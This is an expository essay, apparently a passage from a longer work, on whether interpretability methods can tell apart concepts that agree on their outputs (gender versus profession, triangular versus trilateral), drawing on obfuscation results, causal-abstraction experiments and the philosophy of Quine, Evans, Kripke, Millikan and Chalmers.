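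Suppose two programs are the same size, and one checks whether a triangle has equal sides while the other checks whether it has equal angles. If an interpretability tool could efficiently identify which of the two a rewritten program came from, it would be a test of the kind the definition rules out. So, given a fast obfuscator, no efficient tool can recover the original concept from every program. Whether this counts as a failure of the tool is debatable, because both rewritten programs might work in the same new way and differ only in their histories.

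The limit applies only to concepts that agree on every input. A gender program and a profession program give different outputs for a female professor's biography, and rewriting preserves every output, so that biography still distinguishes them. The definition doesn't establish how hard such an input is to find, or whether a tool could distinguish the programs without one. It therefore leaves open whether internals can distinguish gender from profession.

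Cryptographers have also studied a stronger goal, which is to rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it. The 2025 paper cites a proof that this is impossible for some programs, so any version of their code reveals more than their outputs do.

Trained networks also may not resemble the worst case. The limit concerns programs that someone has rewritten to hide how they work, while ordinary training adjusts weights only to reduce errors. People recognized the gender features in SHIFT, and simple attention patterns helped predict which rule the bracket models followed. These successes show that some trained networks are far from the worst case, but nobody has proved that all of them are.

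### Are simple mappings enough?

The obvious response to the theorem about flexible mappings is to allow only simple mappings, and some evidence supports this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although researchers had found nonlinear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences.

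However, linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a grammatical rule that no competent model of English follows, in which the verb is singular after "the man next to the counter" and plural after "the woman next to the counter." They then found a linear mapping for Pythia-1B under which swapping "gender" between sentences changed the verb as the false rule predicts. The mapping had joined a direction that separates men from women to one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

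The same thing can happen with the biographies. Suppose a layer stores profession as p and gender as g, each +1 or −1, and the classifier uses only p. A researcher describes the layer with two new variables:

u = g and w = g − p

Translating back gives g = u and p = u − w. On the ambiguous set, p and g are equal, so w is always 0. Swapping u from a female nurse into a male professor makes u = −1 and leaves w at 0, so p = −1 and the classifier outputs "nurse." Swapping w changes nothing. The profession classifier therefore passes every test for using gender. The mapping used in these tests is linear, and its variable u matches gender in any text.

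General text could expose the mistake. If one text describes a male professor and another describes a female professor, swapping u between them should change only gender. Here the swap also changes p, although p was the same in both texts. The researcher would see this by comparing the altered activations with those the second text produces.

*Parasite Features* used ablation as a further check. In Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly more flexible mapping than the usual one found a feature for carrying the one when adding two-digit numbers, and swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. But deleting the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model can apparently add without this feature, although backup components could have partly compensated for the deletion. The most restricted mappings, which only rotate the activations, worked less well in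 these experiments, but the paper proves that they can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

### Shorter explanations, agreement and prediction

Preferring the smallest explanation removes some needless complexity, such as a mapping that performs the algorithm's computation itself. But more than one explanation still remained in the networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. The preference also can't decide between two equally simple mechanisms. It could even favor the wrong concept, such as gender instead of profession, because a few pronouns reveal gender while a profession may take many words to recognize.

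Agreement between methods is better evidence, provided the methods could have failed in different ways. Features that more of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared were easier to interpret on average, so retraining with new seeds is a useful filter. But ten methods that all learn from biographies of male professors and female nurses may all confuse gender with profession, and their agreement would then add very little. A swap and an ablation together, or either one with a probe trained on general text, give more independent evidence than three probes trained on the same biographies.

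Another weakness is that a large set of possible explanations will contain some that fit by luck. Predictions made in advance address this. Suppose a researcher has 45,000 wrong explanations, each with an even chance of getting any one yes-or-no result right. After ten results, about 44 will fit all ten. If the researcher instead picks one of them before seeing the results, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting all ten. Such a test can expose an explanation that had looked perfect, as it did when the flexible mappings failed on new names.

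Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not mind having several explanations. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but predict the same orbit. A developer could likewise accept two accounts of a classifier that make the same predictions about every biography and every repair. But accepting either explanation would be risky with Marks's "true" and "true according to smart humans," which can differ on statements that people can't check.

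## Are concepts that always agree still different concepts?

"True" and "true according to smart humans" differ on some statements, even if nobody can find out which ones. Other pairs of concepts agree about everything that exists, and a few agree about everything that could exist. Philosophers disagree about whether a pair of this last kind is two concepts or one concept with two names.

A term's extension is the class of things it is true of. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps have the same extension but differ in meaning. If a concept were just its extension, the two phrases would express the same concept. That seems wrong, because a person can understand both phrases without knowing that the same animals have both organs, which biologists had to discover by examining animals.

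A natural way to distinguish the two concepts is to count possible animals as well as actual ones. An animal could have evolved with a heart but some way of cleaning its blood other than kidneys, so "has a heart" would be true of it and "has kidneys" would be false. Philosophers use "intension" for what a term applies to in every possible situation. For a classifier, the intension corresponds to its full table of inputs and outputs, including inputs that nobody will ever supply.

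This repair doesn't help with triangles. A closed, straight-sided figure is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. No possible figure is one without being the other, so the two terms have the same intension as well as the same extension. The heart example shows that two concepts can differ even if they agree in every actual case. It is much harder to decide whether they can differ if they agree in every possible case.

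### One property or two?

The question is hard partly because "concept" can mean either a way of thinking about something or the property being thought about. A child can count the sides of a figure without knowing what an angle is, so counting sides and counting angles are different ways of thinking. That doesn't show that the figure has two properties. In *Hyperintensionality*, a debate in The Philosophers' Magazine, one speaker similarly distinguishes treating necessary equivalents as the same in reality from treating them as the same in language.

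In *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, Marshall (2022) uses the name "modal theory" for the view that properties are identical whenever they necessarily belong to the same things. The theory is simple and doesn't posit unnecessary properties. Its defenders can say that the child and someone who counts angles think about one property in two ways.

Some philosophers think concepts that always agree can still differ, and they call such distinctions hyperintensional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) lists many possible examples. For instance, people are more inclined to expect success when told they have a 40 percent chance of succeeding than when told they have a 60 percent chance of failing. This example concerns how people represent the world, but others seem to be about the world itself. It sounds right to say that the proposition that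 snow is white is true because snow is white, and wrong to say the reverse, although neither fact can hold without the other. David Lewis, who often treated properties as sets of possible things, suggested that a more structured account could distinguish "triangular" from "trilateral."

Timothy Williamson, a leading critic of such distinctions, thinks these intuitions are unreliable. People accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" more readily than "Vera is a female fox because Vera is a vixen." But "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so the two sentences should mean the same thing. He suspects people simply prefer explanations that go from familiar words to less familiar ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers have disputed his account of how people make these judgments, partly on experimental grounds. The vixen example shows that a difference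 in how two sentences sound isn't enough to establish a difference in the world, though some of the other examples may still reflect real differences.

Sober (1982), in *Why Logically Equivalent Predicates May Pick out Different Properties*, tried to settle the question with a machine. It takes pieces of wire and has two detectors in a row:

1. One detector passes a wire on only if it is a closed figure with straight sides.
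2. The other receives what the first has passed on, and lets it out only if it has three angles.

Sober described a machine that outputs only triangular pieces of wire. He argued that a wire comes out because it is a closed figure with three angles, not because it is a closed figure with three sides. If one property causes the output and the other doesn't, they can't be the same property.

Marshall objects that this account treats two steps as one. When the wire reaches the second detector, only its three angles matter. The fact that it is closed is as irrelevant by then as its color. So the cause at this step is "having three angles," rather than "being a closed figure with three angles." A figure can have three angles without having three sides, as an open zigzag of four straight pieces does.

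A second machine could have a last detector that counts sides instead of angles. The two machines would let out exactly the same wires, whatever anyone fed them. But if an engineer removed the last detector from each machine and tested both detectors on the open zigzag, the angle detector would pass it and the side detector would not. The detectors respond to different properties, since a wire can have one without the other, and the machines agree only because their first detectors remove every wire that would reveal the difference. A defender of the modal theory can therefore accept that the machines work differently without accepting that being triangular and being trilateral are two properties.

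### Fitting a rule and following it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, raised a similar problem about grammar. Suppose two sets of grammatical rules allow exactly the same English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one set, and boys at another school learn it from the other. The boys all end up sounding alike, and both sets of rules fit their speech, but each set guides only the boys who learned it and can state it.

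Both sets of rules also fit the speech of native English speakers who never learned either. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that one set could still be correct, because speakers follow it without being aware of it. Quine asked what could make this true, since behavior can fit a law without being guided by it, as a falling stone fits the law of gravity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* makes the same point with a cyclist who rounds a corner in accordance with equations she doesn't know.

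Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. Quine thought it would be circular for linguists to ask speakers which division is right, because the linguists don't yet know what their question means. They first need to say what would count as evidence for one division over the other.

Quine left open the possibility of such evidence. It would have to come from speakers' dispositions other than which sentences they accept, since the two grammars agree on those. He suggested that it might include which ways of transforming a sentence speakers find acceptable. Chomsky answered that linguists face only the uncertainty that every science faces when several theories fit the data. Most philosophers seem to think this reply succeeds, though King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that it doesn't.

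### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed the missing kind of evidence in 1981. Evans's example, which Wright (1986) sets out in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, is a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. For instance, "a" names John and "F" means bald, so "Fa" is true if John is bald.

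One theory of this language is a list of 100 rules, one for each sentence. Another theory is compositional and derives the meaning of each sentence from its parts, using ten rules for the names, ten for the predicates, and one under which a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the thing named. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence.

Evans suggested that they still make different claims about what goes on in a speaker. Under the list theory, each sentence has its own underlying state in the speaker, presumably in the brain. Under the compositional theory, each word has one, and understanding a sentence involves the states for both of its words. This leads to different predictions:

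| | List | Compositional theory |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying states | 100 | 20 |
| States involved in understanding one sentence | 1 | 2 |
| New sentences understood after learning ten that together contain every word | 0 | up to 90 |
| Sentences lost if one state fails | 1 | 10 |

If people who forget "Fa" usually also forget every other sentence with "a" or every other sentence with "F", that is good evidence against the list.

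Wright accepts that such findings would matter but doubts that they support a theory about meaning. A researcher could keep the list and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with "a." This would describe the same causes without crediting the speaker with a rule that "a" refers to John. Wright also points out that the compositional theory has 21 rules but Evans's account has only 20 states, so the rule for joining names with predicates has no state of its own.

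Martin Davies developed the proposal further. According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he aimed to choose between theories by asking whose structure matches the causal structure in the speaker. He saw that patterns of loss are not enough to decide this. A speaker might store all 100 meanings separately, in a grid of memory cells with ten rows and ten columns, where nutrients keep the cells working. If the supply to the row for "a" fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences with "a" together, as the compositional theory predicts, even though the speaker has only a list. The sentences disappear together because the nutrients affect whole rows, whatever information the cells contain.

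Davies therefore also considered how speakers revise what they know. Suppose a speaker learns that "a" names Harry and not John. If one state represents the meaning of "a," changing that state corrects all ten sentences that contain "a." If the speaker instead has a list with one cell per sentence, correcting one cell leaves the other nine wrong, even though the cells share their nutrients.

Revision could also distinguish between two theories that are more alike. One has a separate rule for joining names with predicates. The other builds this rule into each of its ten predicate rules, which leaves 20 rules in total. Suppose everyone started using "Fa" to mean that John used to be bald, and the meanings of all other sentences changed in the same way. A speaker with the separate joining rule could adapt by changing only that rule, while a speaker without it would have to change all ten predicate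 rules.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that revision solves the problem, because someone could invent another version of the nutrient story, such as one in which the list comes with a device that copies every correction to the rest of the row. One possible reply is that this speaker no longer has a mere list, because a device that finds every sentence with "a" and changes it in the right way already does much of what a rule for "a" would do.

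A follower of Quine could object that learning, forgetting and revising are also behavior. If two speakers understand the same 100 sentences but stop understanding them in different patterns, they behave differently. Evans may then have met the demand for further evidence without giving an example of two rules that agree on all behavior. Ablating a classifier is a similar test, because researchers still judge the result by the classifier's outputs.

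A real disagreement requires two speakers who would also learn, forget and revise in the same way, but whose brains work differently. Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the brain would decide which theory was true of each speaker. Wright replied that scientists would choose between accounts of the brain by looking at patterns of learning and loss. If those patterns are the same, it is unclear what it would mean for the speakers to follow different rules, even though their brains clearly differ.

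Evans may be right about causes, but he did not think his underlying states were beliefs. A rat that avoids a poisonous food has little more than a disposition to avoid it. A person who believes the food is poisonous may also warn her family, or take tiny doses to become immune. The state for "a" is more like the rat's, because it only helps the speaker understand sentences with "a." *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such states are not a form of knowledge.

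### Function, algorithm and implementation

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed a distinction in 1982 that makes this dispute easier to follow. He described information-processing systems at three levels. His example was a cash register:

- Function: what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds prices.
- Algorithm: how it represents the inputs and which steps it takes. It might use decimal digits and carry from one column to the next, or it might use binary numbers.
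- Implementation: what physically carries out the steps, such as gears or transistors.

The list and the compositional theory pair the same sentences with the same meanings, so they describe the same function, but they are different algorithms. The nutrients are part of the implementation, and Davies's example shows that when an unusual implementation breaks down, it can make one algorithm look like another. The two triangle machines also compute the same function with different algorithms.

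Wright suggests approaching language in a similar order, and compares it to studying how pigeons home. A theorist would first write a program that could guide a bird home using what it can sense, then ask how a physical device could run the program and whether pigeons contain such a device. He adds that nothing guarantees one brain state for each rule of the program, so even a correct algorithm may not have parts that anyone can find and damage one at a time.

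The side-counting and angle-counting machines have the same concept if concepts are tied to functions, and different concepts if they are tied to algorithms. Marr's levels don't settle which view is right. Marr's description of the function also includes why it suits the task, as well as its inputs and outputs. Addition is right for a cash register because the total should not depend on the order of the items, and buying nothing should cost nothing. These reasons come from what shops need, so nobody could find them by taking the machine apart.

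### Which function does an adding machine compute?

Saul Kripke (1982) doubted that the workings of a machine even settle which function it computes. He introduced a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if "+" means plus, but 5 if it has always meant quus, which matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All of the person's earlier answers fit both meanings. Kripke asked what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. His imagined skeptic replies that there is no such fact, and that even someone who knew everything about the person's mind and past behavior could not find one.

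An obvious answer is that the person was always disposed to say 125. This answer looks even more convincing for a machine, because an ordinary adding circuit repeats the same step for each column of digits and has no part that compares numbers with 57. An engineer can see this without testing any large numbers, and can predict that the circuit will output 125. If plus and quus are the only candidates and the circuit works as designed, its mechanism determines which one it computes.

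Kripke gave two reasons why this is not enough. A physical machine can only handle numbers up to some size before it runs out of memory or wears out, whereas addition covers all numbers. Many functions agree with addition on everything the machine can do and differ beyond that. Machines also break. If a part sticks and the machine outputs 11 for 7 + 5, we say it added wrongly, but it might also be a perfectly good machine for a function that gives 11 here. Kripke argued that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer wanted, and a designer could have wanted the part to stick.

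Defenders of dispositions reply that we should consider what the machine would do with unlimited memory and no faults. Kripke objected that nobody knows what would happen to a brain enlarged without limit. Jerry Fodor thought Kripke was asking for too much, since physicists use the gas laws, which assume perfectly elastic molecules, without knowing everything that would happen if molecules really were like that.

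I think we can separate Kripke's two reasons at this point.

The reply about idealization works well for limits of size, because the circuit's repeated step indicates how a larger version would continue. It works less well for faults, because to imagine the machine without them we must already know which of its features are faults, and nothing about the stuck part itself marks it as one.

Suppose a machine accepts only numbers below 57. Plus and quus agree on every input it can receive, and nothing inside it has to match one better than the other. If there is still a fact about which one it computes, that fact must depend on something outside the machine, such as what its builder wanted it to do.

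### Horses, cows and frogs

Errors cause similar trouble for theories of what a mental state stands for. On a simple causal theory, a state stands for whatever causes it. Suppose horses usually cause a certain state in someone, but on dark nights cows sometimes cause it too. We would like to say that the state stands for horses and the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But on the simple theory, the state stands for "horse or cow on a dark night," so the person was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because any error can be made correct by using "or" to add its cause to what the state stands for.

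Fodor's own solution is to compare the two causal connections. Cows cause the state only because they look like horses, which already cause it. If horses did not cause the state, cows would not either, but horses would still cause it if cows did not. The state therefore stands for horses. Critics have questioned whether anything could explain this one-way dependence except that the state already means "horse."

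Ruth Millikan and others look to biological function instead. A heart makes a thumping sound whenever it pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals alive and explains why they still have hearts. A silent heart that pumped blood would have done just as well. In the same way, a state in an animal's brain stands for whatever it had to correspond to for the animal's ancestors to benefit from it. The state can fail to correspond to that thing, and so be wrong, just as a heart can fail to pump.

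Frogs show both the appeal and the limits of this answer. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are mostly flies, but it also snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it by a researcher. On Millikan's view the frog has made a mistake, because only food helped its ancestors survive. Karen Neander, who also explains meaning by function, holds that the frog's internal state stands for something small, dark and moving, since that is what its visual system evolved to detect. On her view the state is correct about the pellet, even though the pellet isn't food.

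Fodor took such cases as a reason to reject the whole approach. Where every small dark thing was a fly, frogs that caught flies and frogs that caught small dark things left equally many offspring, so selection alone can't determine which description is correct. Millikan could answer that selection involves causes, and that flies helped frogs because they were nutritious, not because they were dark. This is a good reply when one property can occur without the other, as with being nutritious and being dark, but it doesn't help distinguish having three sides from having three angles in a closed figure, because no ancestor could have benefited from one without the other.

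### Does a rock run every program?

Identifying concepts by causal structure seems to avoid questions about purpose and history, but it only works if there is a fact about which causal structure a system has. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any system has the structure of every finite-state automaton (an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument and replies to it.

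Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. Putnam takes a rock and observes it for seven minutes. Tiny influences from its surroundings keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. He labels its successive states s₁ to s₇, then counts s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as state A and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as state B. Under this description the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any sequence of states, so the rock seems to run any program that takes no input.

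Chalmers replies that running a program requires more than going through the right states once. If the system were in state A at another time, or under slightly different conditions, it would still have to move to state B. It must also have the right transitions for states it doesn't enter on a particular occasion. The rock meets neither condition. A gust of wind could have put it in a state that Putnam's description doesn't cover.

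However, a system only slightly more complex than a rock meets both conditions. It needs a clock that reliably moves through a series of states and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Chalmers shows that any system with these two parts implements every automaton without inputs, and he concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

Two machines that take inputs can always give the same output and still seem to compute different things. Suppose one outputs zero whatever number it receives, while the other works out whether the number is prime and outputs zero either way. The second machine also outputs zero at every step of its calculation, so timing doesn't distinguish the two. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, its states can be mapped to those of the second so that every transition comes out right, including those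 that never occur. Under that mapping, the first machine also counts as testing for primes, even though only the second seems to. The mapping exists because the record contains everything needed to work out what state the second machine would be in, and the mapping itself can include that calculation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about flexible mappings relies on the same kind of freedom.

There is also a mathematical reason why states without parts can't separate the two machines. If two finite-state automata always give the same outputs for the same inputs, they both also implement the same simpler automaton, which gives those outputs too. For the zero machine and the prime-tester, this is the automaton that always outputs zero. If only the simplest automaton that explains the outputs mattered, all machines with the same outputs would count as the same.

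Chalmers therefore revises his account so that each state is a list of components, such as the cells in a computer's memory, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must affect each other as the program specifies, for every combination of their values. A record of past inputs is no longer enough, because changing one component would have the wrong effects on the others.

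Fake implementations remain possible in principle, but every component would have to keep a record of all the others. With three components, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times its original length. Chalmers still thinks a complete account should exclude such systems, but says he doesn't know exactly how. Requiring separate regions may also be too strict, since an ordinary computer can move data around in its memory.

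In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which any open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. He rejects the appeal to what the system would have done in other circumstances. His objection may be serious for consciousness, where it seems odd that states a brain never enters should affect what someone feels, but it matters less for concepts. A thermometer that showed the right temperature once by chance would not be measuring it, because it would have shown the same number on a colder day.

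The reply to Putnam makes it an objective matter whether a system implements a given program, but a system can implement many programs at once. A computer runs several, and each can be described in more or less detail. Causal structure therefore rules out most descriptions of a system but leaves more than one.

### Three ways to count concepts

The surviving views differ in what they take to make two concepts the same: their extension, the causal structure that produces the answers, or the function that a system has because of its history. The table applies them to pairs of machines that never differ in output:

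| What makes concepts the same | Side-counter and angle-counter, both built to find triangles | Two identical machines for numbers below 57, one built for plus and the other for quus |
|---|---|---|
| Extension, including all possible inputs | Same | Same |
| Causal structure | Different | Same |
| Function and history | Same | Different |

Under the extensional view, mechanisms that could never differ in output compute the same concept by definition, and any other differences between them are implementation details. This view is clear, and it is enough for anyone who only wants to predict outputs. Its drawback is that the prime-tester computes the same concept as a machine that always outputs zero, even though the prime-tester treats 7 and 8 differently internally.

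That difference counts if concepts depend on causal structure. But two angle-counters might differ only in the material of their wires, or in whether they start at the left or the right, and few people would say they have different concepts. Anyone who defends this view therefore has to choose a level of description at which differences matter. Evans's tests are one way to choose, because they exclude differences that would never affect what a speaker learns, loses or revises.

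If a concept depends on function and history, very different mechanisms can have the same concept, and identical mechanisms can have different ones. This view also explains how a machine can be wrong, which neither of the other views does by itself. But Donald Davidson imagined a bolt of lightning that turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him by chance. The copy would walk and talk like Davidson, but it would have no history, so on this view its thoughts would not be about anything. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, while others reject the view because of it.

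The views may serve different purposes. Someone who only sorts closed wires can ignore whether the machine counts sides or angles. An engineer who wants to reuse its last detector on open wires needs to know which it counts, because a side detector and an angle detector will pass different open wires. If the machine ever passes a square, both people will need to know what it was built to find before they can call that a mistake.
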